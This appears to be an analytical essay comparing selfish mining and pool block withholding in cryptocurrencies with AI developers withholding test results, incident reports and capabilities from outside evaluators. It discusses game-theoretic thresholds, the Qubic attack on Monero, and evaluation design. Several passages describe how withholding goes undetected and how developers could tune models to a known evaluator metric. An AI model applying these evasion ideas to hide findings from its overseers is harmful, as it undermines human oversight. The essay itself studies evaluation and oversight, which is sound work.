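Selfish mining works because honest miners abandon their own branch as soon as another is one block longer. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, 2026) proposes that miners be slower to switch. Under its rule, called inertial mining, miners still publish blocks immediately and build on the end of the chain, but they switch to a branch that doesn't extend their own only if it is longer by at least a fixed margin, I. As long as everyone follows the rule, no such branch appears and miners behave as they do in Bitcoin now.

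If a selfish miner released two hidden blocks against one honest block, other miners would no longer switch to its chain. It would need a lead of at least I blocks, and long leads are rare. For a miner with 40% of the computing power that follows Selfish-Mine, each lead is two thirds as common as a lead one block shorter, so a lead of ten is less than 3% as common as a lead of one.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that if every miner has less than half of the computing power and the margin is large enough, inertial mining is an equilibrium, meaning that no miner can gain by being the only one to depart from it. Showing that Selfish-Mine fails is easy, but ruling out every other strategy is hard. To do so, they attribute the loss of each displaced honest block to one of the dishonest miner's blocks. Let α be the probability that the miner finds the next block. A block's impact is α for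 every honest block whose loss is attributed to it, plus 1 − α if it ends up on the longest chain. A miner who mines honestly keeps the blocks it finds, so its average impact per discovery is α(1 − α). With a large enough margin, no strategy can do better in the long run, because a block that might displace many others also runs a high risk of going stale.

No margin helps against a miner with more than half of the mining power, because its chain will eventually be the longest by any margin. That miner ends up with practically all the rewards in every equilibrium.

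The proof does not settle whether Bitcoin should adopt the rule. Mueller-Frank and colleagues say the required margin grows as the largest miner approaches half of the mining power, but they have not calculated how large it must be. They expect it to be practical unless a miner is extremely close to half. Their model also leaves out network outages, which split miners into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Waiting for a long lead after an accidental fork would be inefficient, so they suggest choosing a branch at random when the fork is only one block long. They believe the proof would still hold with this change.

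Even with these reservations, the result shows that the one-third threshold depends on Bitcoin's particular rule for switching branches. Miners can hide blocks equally well under both rules, and the puzzle and rewards are the same. Only the response to a late release differs, and that moves the point at which withholding becomes profitable from about one third to one half. A comparable threshold for AI developers, if one exists, would similarly depend on how an evaluator and the other developers treat late results.

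### How long a selfish miner must wait

All these thresholds concern long-run income, but selfish mining starts with a loss. Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh (2026), in *When Does Being Selfish Pay Off?*, estimate that the original strategy typically needs tens of weeks to break even. Doger and Ulukus found shorter waits, which is compatible with this estimate because the wait depends on how far the miner is above the threshold. Finkbeiner et al. also find that the strategy that breaks even soonest is often not the one that eventually earns the most. A selfish miner that pays others to support it can break even up to 15 times sooner than one of the same size that doesn't.

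*Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) criticizes Negy, Rizun and Sirer's proposal to shorten the wait by alternating between selfish and honest mining. For a miner with a 10% share and γ = 0.9, the early lead doesn't last, because the puzzle becomes harder again after the honest period. The miner stays ahead only after about the 13th difficulty adjustment, or roughly half a year.

Negy, Rizun and Sirer's example shows how both sides can be right. The miner earns about 15 fewer rewards in each selfish period than it would by mining honestly, and about 17 extra in each honest period that follows. It is therefore two rewards ahead after the second adjustment and about 13 behind after the third. The accumulated gains take six or seven such cycles to cover the loss from another selfish period. A miner that stopped after one cycle would keep its two rewards, a gain of about half a percent.

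Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh tested alternation across a much wider range of strategies and call its benefits "largely overstated". Switching rarely beat the best single strategy in either time to break even or eventual profit. This is strong evidence against switching on a fixed schedule. A miner whose share of the computing power changes from day to day has a better reason to switch, as a real attack in 2025 illustrates.

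### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025, a mining pool called Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a digital currency that, like Bitcoin, relies on mining. Qubic described its activity as a demonstration of selfish mining. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reconstructs what happened.

Monero blocks do not show who mined them, so Lee and Kim identified Qubic's by a distinctive pattern in a field that pools can fill as they like. Qubic later published keys that prove which rewards it had received, and all the blocks confirmed this way fit the pattern. To find stale blocks, which public records of the chain leave out, Lee and Kim ran their own Monero node for part of the period and collected data from five public nodes. They added data that Monero users had intercepted from Qubic's network, including 22 blocks that none of these nodes had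 received. They acknowledge that they probably still missed some stale blocks.

Over the whole period, Qubic found about 22% of Monero's blocks. Its share approached or briefly exceeded one half in a few six-hour windows, but not over any full day or week. Lee and Kim identified when Qubic was withholding blocks by looking for stretches of at least four hours with two or more stale blocks in every hour, and merging stretches separated by short gaps. Qubic's average share across the ten resulting intervals was 28.02%. Few other miners built on its blocks in a tie, so γ was close to zero. Lee and Kim attribute this to Qubic's blocks reaching other computers late.

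With those values, Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that Qubic would receive 25.5% of the rewards. Qubic often published its hidden blocks earlier than Selfish-Mine prescribes, apparently to avoid risky ties. Lee and Kim modeled a more cautious strategy like this, which would yield 17.8%. They place Qubic's behavior between the two strategies, so the models predict a loss of 9% to 36% compared with honest mining.

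Qubic's reported share of the rewards averaged 25.3% over the ten intervals, about a tenth less than the 28.02% that honest mining would have brought. By the revenue figures in Lee and Kim's table, it did better than honest mining in only two intervals, the third and the ninth. The results for individual intervals are less certain, because the block counts in the same table imply slightly different revenues, and Lee and Kim name other intervals as profitable in the text. The block counts give an average share of 25.9%, which is also below 28.02%.

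The pattern across the intervals also fits the theory. In the four intervals where Qubic's share was close to one third, it earned within two percentage points of what it would have earned by mining honestly. In the interval with its smallest share, 23.5%, it received 17.9% of the rewards. This is stronger evidence than a match between a formula and a simulation built on the same assumptions, though one campaign by one pool is still a small sample.

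The campaign hurt everyone else too. Judging from the block counts, about one in six blocks found during the ten intervals went stale, including nearly a quarter of Qubic's own. Accidental forks had almost always been one block long before the campaign, but forks of several blocks became more frequent during it, which made recent payments less reliable. Qubic attacked even though it was mostly below the threshold. If it wanted publicity more than coins, its behavior could not have been predicted from the threshold, which only shows when withholding increases mining income.

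Qubic also had difficulty keeping its blocks secret, because it had to send its members instructions over an open network that Monero users monitored. According to accounts that Lee and Kim treat as anecdotal, these users reconstructed some of the hidden blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages, but the users quickly broke the first version of the encryption. Qubic then left certain transactions out of the information it shared, so outsiders could no longer rebuild the blocks in time. The standard model assumes that a selfish miner can hide its branch without difficulty, but a public pool can't rely on that.

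Lee and Kim suspect that Qubic turned selfish mining on and off within the ten intervals as its computing power fluctuated. They show that this can be profitable even if a miner's average share is below the threshold. Suppose a miner with γ = 0 has 40% of the computing power half of the time and 20% otherwise, and the changes are too quick for the difficulty to follow. If it always mines honestly, it receives 30% of the rewards. If it withholds blocks only while it has 40%, the figures in the previous section imply that it receives 31.7%. It gains by withholding only when its current share is above the threshold, which differs from alternating between selfish and honest mining at a constant share. Monero also adjusts its difficulty frequently, so a miner there benefits sooner than it would in Bitcoin.

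### Can anyone tell?

Selfish mining can be detected afterward because it produces many stale blocks, and other miners have at least their own as evidence. The miner with 40% in the previous section would cause nearly 30% of all blocks to go stale, which is hundreds of times Bitcoin's usual rate and too high to be mistaken for ordinary delay.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues note that observers have seen little sign of selfish mining in more than sixteen years of Bitcoin. They cite a 2024 statistical study by Li, Campajola and Tessone that found evidence consistent with the practice in several smaller currencies, most strongly in Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. The risk of discovery may deter large miners, because if users noticed an attack and lost confidence, the currency's price could fall and the miner's larger share of the rewards might be worth less money.

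An attacker can avoid leaving such obvious traces. Bahrani and Weinberg (2023), in *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, designed a strategy that produces stale blocks in the same statistical pattern as an honest network with longer delays. In their model, ordinary delay causes a stale block at each position in the chain with a fixed probability, independently of other positions. Their selfish miner raises that probability but keeps the positions independent, so the stale blocks don't cluster in a way that would reveal the attack. Maintaining this pattern limits what the miner can do, and the strategy is guaranteed to be profitable only above a 38.2% share of mining power.

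The total number of stale blocks still rises. To recognize the attack, an observer would need to know how many stale blocks to expect from the network's real delays, and to measure those delays independently of the blocks.

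## Is withholding inside a mining pool a closer match?

Pool block withholding looks more like AI reporting than selfish mining does, because a pool has a manager who judges members by what they submit, and a cheating member never reveals what it found. In selfish mining, miners check one another's blocks without an evaluator, and a hidden block pays off only once its finder releases it. Eyal and Sirer mention pool block withholding in their 2013 paper but call it unrelated to their own attack, since a selfish pool attacks the whole network, while a withholding member attacks its own pool. The two practices also differ in how size matters, because in the standard model of pool block withholding an attacker of any size can gain and one third is not a threshold.

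### Partial and full solutions

Full solutions are too rare to show how much work each pool member does, so the pool manager also collects partial solutions, which meet an easier target than Bitcoin's own. Members find these often, at a rate proportional to their computing power. A small, predictable proportion also meet Bitcoin's target and are valid blocks. The manager publishes those blocks, collects the rewards and, in the simplest arrangement, divides them according to how many partial solutions each member sent.

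A member can't keep a block for itself, because the block already names the pool as the recipient of the reward. But it can see which of its solutions are full, throw those away and submit the rest. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, called this sabotage and saw no direct benefit for the saboteur. In a pool that pays only when it finds a block, a saboteur with a tenth of the pool's computing power cuts every member's pay by a tenth, including its own.

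The manager may notice that someone is cheating without being able to tell who. Eyal (2014), in *The Miner's Dilemma*, explains that a large pool can compare the number of full solutions it receives with the number its partial solutions imply. That comparison is useless for a single small member. Suppose a member that would expect to find one full solution a year leaves after a month without submitting any. About 92% of honest members that size would also have found none in a month. Lerner (2026), in *APoW*, attributes the difficulty to the puzzle itself, because an unsuccessful search leaves no record that anyone can check.

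### One pool infiltrates another

Withholding blocks from a pool becomes profitable when the attacker also mines elsewhere. Courtois and Bahack (2014), in *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency*, proposed splitting computing power between honest mining and withholding in other pools. Eyal then analyzed the case in which one pool secretly enrolls some of its machines in another.

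Let the network's total computing power be 1, and let the attacking pool have m₁ of it and the victim m₂. The attacker moves x of its power into the victim pool, where those machines submit only partial solutions. Since they produce no blocks, only 1 − x of the network's power does useful work. After the difficulty adjustment, the attacker's share of all rewards is

(m₁ − x)/(1 − x) + x·m₂/[(1 − x)(m₂ + x)].

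The first term is what the attacker earns by mining honestly with its remaining machines. The second is the infiltrators' share of the victim pool's earnings. The pool earns m₂/(1 − x), and the infiltrators receive x/(m₂ + x) of that because their partial solutions look like everyone else's.

Suppose each pool has 20% of the total computing power and the attacker uses 2% of the total to infiltrate the victim, so that m₁ = m₂ = 0.2 and x = 0.02. The first term is 0.18/0.98, or 0.1837, and the second is 0.004/0.2156, or 0.0186. The attacker's total is about 0.2022, compared with 0.2 for honest mining, a gain of 1.1%. The victim's own members fall from 0.2 to 0.1855, a loss of 7.2%. All the other miners together rise from 0.6 to 0.6122, a gain of 2.0%, which is nearly twice the attacker's percentage gain.

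As in selfish mining, the profit comes from the difficulty adjustment. Before the adjustment, the attacker's income is only 0.1982 of the normal total, because its infiltrators dilute the victim's pay and contribute nothing. The attacker comes out ahead about 26 days after the attack starts.

For very small x, the first term is approximately m₁ − x + m₁x and the second is approximately x, so the attacker gains about m₁x. The infiltrators earn almost what they would have earned by honest mining, while the easier puzzle raises the income of every machine that still mines. The gain is positive for any m₁ above zero and grows with m₁, because a larger attacker owns more of the machines that still mine.

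The approximation overstates the gain once the infiltrators noticeably dilute the victim's pay. In the example, m₁x is 0.004, nearly double the true gain of 0.0022. Rearranging the full formula shows that the attack pays only while x is below m₁m₂/(1 − m₁), which is 0.05 here. An attacker of any size can therefore gain, provided that it infiltrates with few enough machines. The table gives the most profitable amount for attackers of four sizes against a victim with 20% of the computing power. (The figures correct a wrong sign before the square root in Eyal's preprint.)

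| Attacker's size | Best infiltrating power | Gain over honest income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.52% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 2.39% | 1.14% |
| 40% | 6.06% | 2.70% |

A larger attacker gains more, even in proportion to its size, but the increase is gradual. If this were the right model for AI developers, a developer's size would affect how much it gained from withholding, but not whether it gained.

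### When both pools attack

The victim can retaliate by infiltrating the attacker. Eyal treats this as a game in which each pool adjusts its infiltration until neither can earn more by changing it. For two pools with 20% each, the possible incomes are as follows, with pool 1's first.

| | Pool 2 mines honestly | Pool 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 mines honestly | 0.2000, 0.2000 | 0.1830, 0.2023 |
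| Pool 1 attacks | 0.2023, 0.1830 | 0.1857, 0.1857 |

Each of the two pools earns more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, each with about 2.3% of the network's mining power, and both earn 7% less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Eyal calls this case the miner's dilemma. Miners outside the two pools gain nearly 5%.

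Eyal's numerical results show that when two pools attack each other, a pool earns more than it would if neither attacked only if it has more than half of all computing power. Retaliation thus raises the share a pool needs to profit from withholding from zero to one half, whereas additional attackers lower the share a miner needs to profit from selfish mining. A pool with less than half still does better by attacking than by staying honest while its rival attacks.

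Wang and Chen (2021), in *The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy*, proved that the game has a single equilibrium when there are two pools. Eyal had used algebra software to argue for a single equilibrium, but later work found a flaw in the method. Wang and Chen also showed that the attacks waste at most half of the pools' combined computing power, a limit reached only when the pools are equal and nobody else is mining. Their model allows some infiltrators to betray the pool that sent them by submitting full solutions to the victim, which reduces the waste because those machines produce blocks again.

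Pool size has a different effect in a variant called fork after withholding. The infiltrator holds back a full solution and submits it only if someone outside the victim pool finds a block, so that the two blocks compete. Doger and Ulukus report that when pools use this variant against each other, the larger one can sometimes escape the dilemma.

Pools seem to attack each other much less than the one-round game predicts. The best-known case dates from 2014, when the Eligius pool announced that withholding had cost it 300 bitcoins. Eyal suggests that pools have reached an open or tacit agreement. They play the game every day, so each can retaliate against an attack, and the prospect of lasting losses may deter them. Eyal considers this agreement fragile, because a victim can't tell which pool sent the infiltrators. Small attacks are also hard to detect, so the rarity of reported attacks is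 weak evidence that pools are holding back.

### How the payment rule changes the result

In Eyal's model, members receive nothing until their pool finds a block. Many large pools instead use pay-per-share, where the manager pays a fixed amount for every partial solution and bears the risk that the pool finds fewer blocks than expected. Rosenfeld concluded that withholding from such a pool could bankrupt its manager but would not enrich the attacker.

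*All-out Attack* (Doger and Ulukus, 2026) shows that this conclusion depends on difficulty staying constant. An attacker with mining share α can put all its machines into the victim pool and withhold every block. It loses almost nothing at first, because the manager still pays for its partial solutions. After difficulty adjusts, its income rises from α to α/(1 − α). With 20% of the computing power, its income would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, a gain of 25%, compared with about 1% in Eyal's example. The other miners also gain 25%, and the manager pays the attacker's entire income out of reserves.

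Lerner classifies withholding as irrational in pools that pay only for recent work when they find a block. That is true if the attacker has all its machines in such a pool, because it then loses income as long as anyone mines elsewhere. But Eyal's attacker keeps most of its machines outside the pool, where they benefit from the easier puzzle. Doger and Ulukus (2026), in *Power Adjusting Games Under Block-Dependent Pool Payout Schemes*, obtain Eyal's formula for all the block-dependent payment schemes they study. They find that paying only for recent work holds up best against more elaborate attacks, though it does not eliminate the gain.

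Pool fees can create a threshold where the basic model has none. If the victim pool's manager keeps a fraction f of the infiltrators' pay, the attacker gains about (m₁ − f)x for small x, so withholding is profitable only if the attacker's size, m₁, exceeds the fee. *All-out Attack* contains nearly the same condition for pay-per-share pools. Eyal put typical fees at 0–3%, which would deter only very small attackers. *Discouraging Pool Block Withholding Attacks in Bitcoins* (2020) finds that managers can make universal honesty an equilibrium through suitable deductions, but by Eyal's formula, deterring a pool with 20% of the computing power would require a deduction of at least 20%.

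This lends some support to only one of the three readings of the original question, (c), a threshold somewhere other than one third. The threshold equals the fee, so a manager can move it by changing the fee. Without a fee, reading (a) fails because small attackers gain, and (b) is true of a lone attacker only because attackers of every size gain, including those above one third.

### The developer as a pool member

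Suppose a developer runs a thousand tests on a new model, sends an outside evaluator 999 unremarkable results and withholds the one that shows dangerous behavior. The evaluator is in much the same position as a pool manager, because it sees only what the developer submits, and the routine results make the developer look cooperative. The evaluator can't tell a withheld result from a test that found nothing. If many developers submit results, it might suspect that serious findings are too rare overall and still not know who is hiding them.

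Even suspecting withholding requires knowing how many results to expect. A pool manager can calculate the expected number of full solutions because every partial solution has the same known chance of being a full one. An evaluator can't use routine test results to make a comparable estimate of how many dangerous behaviors a model has.

The larger difference is that an infiltrator receives part of the victim pool's income, and the attack depends on this payment. Without it, the second term of Eyal's formula disappears, and the attacker in the example earns 0.18/0.98, or 0.1837, instead of 0.2. Withholding would then lose money for any attacker smaller than the whole network. An evaluator doesn't ordinarily divide income among the developers that report to it, so neither the gain of m₁x nor its growth with size carries over.

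The nearest equivalent to the infiltrator's pay is reputation. If customers trust every developer in a respected testing scheme, one that hides its worst results benefits from trust earned by the others' honesty. If customers find out, the honest members may lose credibility too. Developers could then face something like the miner's dilemma. Each would prefer to conceal its bad results while the others report theirs, but all would lose if the scheme became worthless. Whether developers face this dilemma depends on how much the scheme's approval is worth and how likely exposure is, and a developer's share of computing power doesn't determine either.

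The reasons for withholding also differ. A withheld block is worthless to the infiltrator, which profits only because the network produces fewer blocks. A developer usually hides a result because of what it would reveal, and may gain from hiding it even if no competitor loses anything and no shared total changes.

The remedies apply to AI evaluation better than the formula does. Rosenfeld described a "pop quiz," in which the manager assigns work with a known solution and flags members who fail to return it. Lerner points out that miners can often recognize such work, because it doesn't build on the latest block, and answer honestly only then. An evaluator that plants a known fault to see whether a developer reports it would face the same problem.

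Rosenfeld preferred to keep members from knowing which solutions are full. Only the manager would hold the secret needed to tell, so a member would have to submit every partial solution without knowing whether it was also full. This would require changing Bitcoin's basic rules. An AI evaluator can do something similar by agreement if it keeps the scoring method secret and receives all of a model's answers before the developer learns which ones matter. This works only for tests the evaluator knows about, and only on the model the developer chooses to supply.

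## Which conditions does the threshold need, and do AI results meet them?

The one-third threshold depends on how blocks compete, how Bitcoin pays for them and how other miners react. Eyal and Sirer's calculation relies on six such conditions, though they do not present them as a list. None of the four things an AI developer can withhold meets all six. Removing one condition can eliminate the gain from withholding, turn it into a loss, or make withholding profitable for a developer of any size.

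### The six conditions

- (1) Cancellation: by publishing a withheld block, a miner can make a rival's block worthless.
- (2) Fixed total: miners compete for shares of a total that stays the same, once the difficulty has adjusted, however many blocks go stale.
- (3) Fungibility and public checking: every block pays the same amount, and anyone can check that it is valid.
- (4) No private value: a block earns nothing unless it joins the main chain.
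- (5) Measurable share: a miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the computing power, which has a definite value.
- (6) Fixed rule: the other miners follow a known rule and do not change it when someone withholds.

These conditions are not unique to Bitcoin. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) notes that selfish mining can be applied to any blockchain that uses the longest-chain rule. The table below gives judgments about whether typical cases of the four kinds of AI result meet the conditions.

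| Condition | Evaluation scores | Capabilities | Failed training runs | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Cancellation | Partly: a higher score can take a rival's rank, but the rival's score stays valid | Rarely: a rival's model still works, though it may lose customers | No: disclosing a dead end saves rivals work | No: one report does not make another untrue |
| (2) Fixed total | Partly: only one developer can rank first, but sales can grow for everyone | No: new abilities can create new demand | No: nobody divides a reward among failures | No: one developer's report takes no payment from another |
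| (3) Fungibility and public checking | No: tests differ, and many are private | No: abilities differ, and outsiders may lack access | No: runs differ, and few can afford to repeat one | No: severity varies, and outsiders may lack the records |
| (4) No private value | No: hiding a poor score protects sales, and any score can guide development | No: the developer can use the ability itself | No: the developer avoids repeating the failure | No: silence can protect its reputation |
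| (5) Measurable share | No: scores also depend on skill and on the test | No: discovery also depends on ideas and on where developers look | Partly: more computing power allows more runs, but failure rates differ | Partly: more use creates more chances for accidents, but safety differs |
| (6) Fixed rule | Partly: a leaderboard can publish its rules, but rivals choose when to submit | No: rivals change their plans | No: rivals choose what to try next | Partly: a law can require reports, but developers may interpret it differently |

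Evaluation scores come closest to meeting the conditions, but only where an evaluator ranks developers against each other. The threshold assumes that a miner must eventually publish to earn anything. That assumption fails for every kind of AI result, because hidden results can have private value.

### If rivals keep their rewards

Suppose Bitcoin paid for every valid block, including those on losing branches, and counted all of them when adjusting the difficulty. A miner with 40% of the computing power would find 40% of the blocks and collect 40% of the rewards whether or not it hid its blocks, so hiding them would only delay its rewards.

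The Fruitchain design comes close to this. If a block goes stale, a later block can include the smaller, reward-earning units it contained, so displacing a block does not necessarily destroy its rewards. Pass and Shi (2017), in *FruitChains*, prove that, as long as honest miners have a majority, any group of them receives at least (1 − δ) times its proportional share over a sufficiently long stretch of the chain. The small number δ measures how far the system can fall short of perfect fairness. They also show that a coalition with less than half of the computing power can multiply its income by at most 1 + 3δ by breaking the rules. With δ = 0.05, honest miners with 30% of the power would receive at least 28.5% of the blocks, and a dishonest group of that size could raise its income by at most 15%.

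The simulations described earlier found a threshold of 38% for this design. This may be consistent with the proof, which permits small gains, because a simulation can count any gain as profit. Either way, weakening cancellation raises the threshold but doesn't stop anyone from hiding blocks.

Among AI developers, cancellation is often absent. If one developer tells an evaluator about an accident in March and another reports a similar accident in April, the evaluator can use both reports. If the first developer had waited until May, the April report would have been just as useful. A developer may have other reasons to delay its report, but the delay doesn't cancel its rival's.

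### If there is no fixed total

As explained earlier, selfish mining can't raise a miner's income unless the difficulty adjusts. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco give an exact formula for the loss. In the notation used here, the miner's income per block found by anyone is

α − (1 − γ)α(1 − α)²(1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α² + 2α³).

The first term is the income from honest mining. The second is the probability that the selfish miner enters a tie and loses its only hidden block. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0, that probability is 0.059, which leaves the 0.341 calculated earlier. If γ = 1, the miner never loses a tie and earns the same as an honest miner.

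A miner that wants to outperform its rivals may still withhold. Kiayias and Stouka (2020), in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, use this distinction to explain why some researchers had found that following Bitcoin's rules was an equilibrium and others had found that it was not. The researchers had made different assumptions about what miners want and whether the difficulty changes. Kiayias and Stouka combine their own proofs with earlier findings to show how large a coalition can be without gaining significantly from breaking the rules.

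| System | Miners care about their total rewards | Miners care about their share of all rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, fixed difficulty | All participants but one | No general guarantee |
| Bitcoin, changing difficulty | No general guarantee | No general guarantee |
| FruitChains, fixed difficulty | All participants but one | Fewer than half of the participants |

The participants in this model have equal computing power, and the guarantees hold with overwhelming probability rather than just on average. In the first row, the rules and the blocks are the same in both columns, and only the miners' aims differ. If a miner with 40% of the power withholds blocks under fixed difficulty, it earns less than before, but its share of all rewards rises to 48.4%. An AI developer that cares mostly about its lead might similarly accept a loss if its rivals lost more.

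The total can be fixed without the difficulty adjustment. Bitcoin's software is gradually phasing out newly created coins, after which miners will depend on users' fees. *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues, 2016) models that future with fees that arrive at a constant rate. If a block goes stale, the fees it collected become available to the winning branch. The total income per day is therefore fixed from the start, and Carlsten and colleagues find a form of selfish mining that pays without an initial loss.

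The mining result can apply to AI developers only if they are dividing a fixed total. A fixed government contract or first place in a ranking could qualify. A growing market does not, because one developer can gain customers without taking them from another.

### If a hidden result is valuable to its owner

The mining model can be changed slightly to show what private value does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a selfish miner's stale block is still worth a fraction *w* of the normal reward to that miner, and that γ = 0. Let *L* be the number of the miner's own blocks that go stale per block found, and λ the number of everyone's blocks that do. After the difficulty adjustment, the miner's income is

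(α − *L* + *wL*) / (1 − λ).

This exceeds α, its income from honest mining, when αλ > (1 − *w*)*L*. The state probabilities given earlier imply that *L*/λ = 1 − 2α. Substituting this and solving for α gives a threshold of

(1 − *w*) / (3 − 2*w*).

If stale blocks keep none of their value (*w* = 0), the threshold is the familiar one third. It falls to one quarter if they keep half, about 8% if they keep 90%, and zero if they keep all of it (*w* = 1). The formula is Eyal and Sirer's with *w* in place of γ, because private value and support from honest miners both reduce what a selfish miner loses from ties.

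If a block were worth more hidden than published, *w* would exceed 1. A miner of any size could then gain by never publishing it, even without cancellation or a difficulty adjustment. An AI developer usually faces a similar choice. The developer gains by withholding a result when *v*, the value of keeping it secret, exceeds *r*, the value of reporting it. *r* can be negative, since reporting a dangerous fault may cost the developer money. Small companies can have damaging secrets too. Size matters only if it changes *v* or *r*, so this comparison gives no reason to expect a threshold at one third.

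Developers have many reasons to value secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that better model designs and training methods let a developer achieve more with the same computing power. It cites an estimate that, about every eight months, algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance. A developer that publishes an improvement gives its competitors the same saving. Unlike a hidden block, the improvement is useful immediately, even if no evaluator ever learns of it.

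### Ten incidents, nine reports

A developer might have ten incidents in a year, report nine minor ones, such as brief outages, and hide the tenth, in which its system caused serious harm. It has then disclosed 90% of its incidents by count. If the hidden incident matters as much as 100 minor ones, the developer has disclosed only 9/109, or about 8%, when incidents are weighted by importance. The 100 is arbitrary, but any large number gives a small share.

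Bitcoin avoids this problem because its blocks work as a unit of account. Mueller-Frank and colleagues compare changing the number of blocks to a stock split, which gives investors more shares without changing what they own. Splitting one incident into five reports would also leave the harm unchanged, but it would make a developer look more forthcoming to an evaluator that counted reports.

A developer can also file a report that leaves out important details. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was then struck by a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi dragged her 20 feet, as Claims Journal (2024) recounts, and Cruise failed to disclose key details of the crash to the federal road-safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company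 agreed to pay $500,000 and to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In a simple count of reported crashes, this one would have counted as disclosed.

Even in Bitcoin, the threshold changes when blocks differ in value. In August 2024, the Babylon project began letting users lock up bitcoins, with a total limit of 1,000. Users offered high fees to get in before the limit was reached, and the fees in one block came to 9.515 bitcoins, compared with 0.138 in the block before it. For seven blocks, fees averaged about three times the fixed reward.

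*Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2025) uses this episode to motivate a model in which some blocks are worth much more than others. When the selfish miner in this model has no private branch, it immediately publishes any block worth more than a cutoff and hides any block worth less. The miner loses little if a low-value block goes stale, and if it builds on that block, the private branch can displace rivals' blocks of any value.

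In Bahrani and colleagues' main calculation, the fixed reward, steadily arriving fees and random bonuses contribute equally to miners' income on average. With γ = 0, the threshold falls from 33% for fixed rewards alone to 26% when steady fees are added and 18% when bonuses are added too. With γ = 1/2, it falls from 25% to 18% and then 9%. Bahrani and colleagues confirmed the income formulas by simulation. The thresholds depend on how much of miners' income comes from each source, so they are not estimates of Bitcoin's current threshold. In the fee-only model that Carlsten and colleagues study, a cutoff strategy can be profitable for a miner with an arbitrarily small share of mining power, even a poorly connected one.

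Grunspan and Pérez-Marco treated varying fees as if every block paid the average. This simplification works for a miner that hides every block it can, but not for one that checks a block's value before deciding whether to hide it. AI developers usually know what a result would reveal before they decide whether to report it, so using an average value per result would be just as misleading in their case.

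The cutoff strategy does not describe AI reporting either. A miner publishes its most valuable blocks at once because publication is how it gets paid, but a developer has the most to lose from publishing a serious incident and may therefore hide the information that others most need to see.

### A share of what?

A hypothetical developer might file 20% of all incident reports, serve 35% of all AI users and own 50% of the computing power. Its share of reports is well below one third, its share of users is just above one third, and its share of computing power is at the point where a miner could take over the whole chain. With γ = 0, Eyal and Sirer's formula would give rewards of about 13%, 37% and 100% for these shares, respectively.

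No single measure suits every kind of result. Computing power may matter for failed training runs, since a developer with more of it can attempt more runs. The number of users may matter for accidents, since each use is another chance for one to happen. But a careful developer with many users could still have fewer accidents than a careless one with few.

A miner's chance of finding a block stays the same from one attempt to the next, because the miner learns nothing about where the solution is from a failed guess. A developer, however, can learn a great deal from a failed training run. If that makes its next attempt more likely to succeed, its chance of making a discovery is not a fixed share of the total.

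Using the share of reports creates another problem, because withholding lowers a developer's share. Suppose one developer is responsible for 40 of 100 incidents. It reports 20, and the others report all 60 of theirs, so the developer appears to account for 20 of 80 incidents, or 25%. An evaluator that focused on members above one third would overlook this developer because it had withheld half its incidents. Successful selfish mining instead raises the miner's visible share of the chain.

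### When the others change their rule

The threshold also depends on honest miners continuing to follow the longest-chain rule. If they were slower to switch branches, as in inertial mining, withholding would not be profitable for any miner with less than half the computing power.

Miners may have their own reasons to abandon the rule. In an example from Carlsten and colleagues, a miner can either extend the chain and collect 5 units of fees, or try to replace the latest block, taking 55 units and leaving 50 for whoever builds on the replacement. Other miners may prefer the replacement if they care about fees. Carlsten and colleagues also simulated miners that learned from experience which strategies paid. In some settings, these miners undercut one another more and more aggressively without settling on a stable strategy.

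AI developers and evaluators are even less likely to keep their responses fixed. A developer that suspects a rival of hiding a strong model may hurry its own release, delay it or change its research plans. An evaluator can add tests or demand more access. Eyal and Sirer note that because Bitcoin's rules are public, a selfish miner would know how any detection system worked and could adjust to avoid it. But an AI evaluator can keep its methods private. It has a reason to do so, since developers who know exactly what it measures may build models to meet that measure, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. If the methods are private, a developer deciding whether to withhold results would have to guess how the evaluator will respond.

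### What silence can prove

Checking an AI result, unlike checking a block, usually requires cooperation between people who have reasons to keep information from each other. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. An evaluator may want to examine a model's inner workings, which the developer wants to protect from theft. The evaluator may also need to hide its test questions so that they don't end up in the training data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that, for this reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested on a semi-private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI rather than the fully private one.

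Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an identifier that discloses nothing else about it, so that evaluators can check that the tested model is the one on sale. Neither this nor Arena's rule on identical models would reveal a stronger model that the developer never submitted.

Incident reports have a similar limitation. A developer can use logs, recordings or witnesses to prove that an accident happened. It can't similarly prove that none happened, because an honest developer with nothing to report and a dishonest one hiding an accident both submit nothing.

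Suppose half of all developers have had a serious incident. If nine in ten of them report it, the chance that a silent developer is hiding one is about 9%. If only two in ten report it, the chance is about 44%. The evaluator can't tell which case it faces from the reports alone, because ten reports could come from about 11 incidents at the higher reporting rate or 50 at the lower one.

Silence from a miner is more informative because the expected number of blocks is known, as with full solutions in a pool. An honest miner with 30% of the computing power would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing none of the next 20 blocks.

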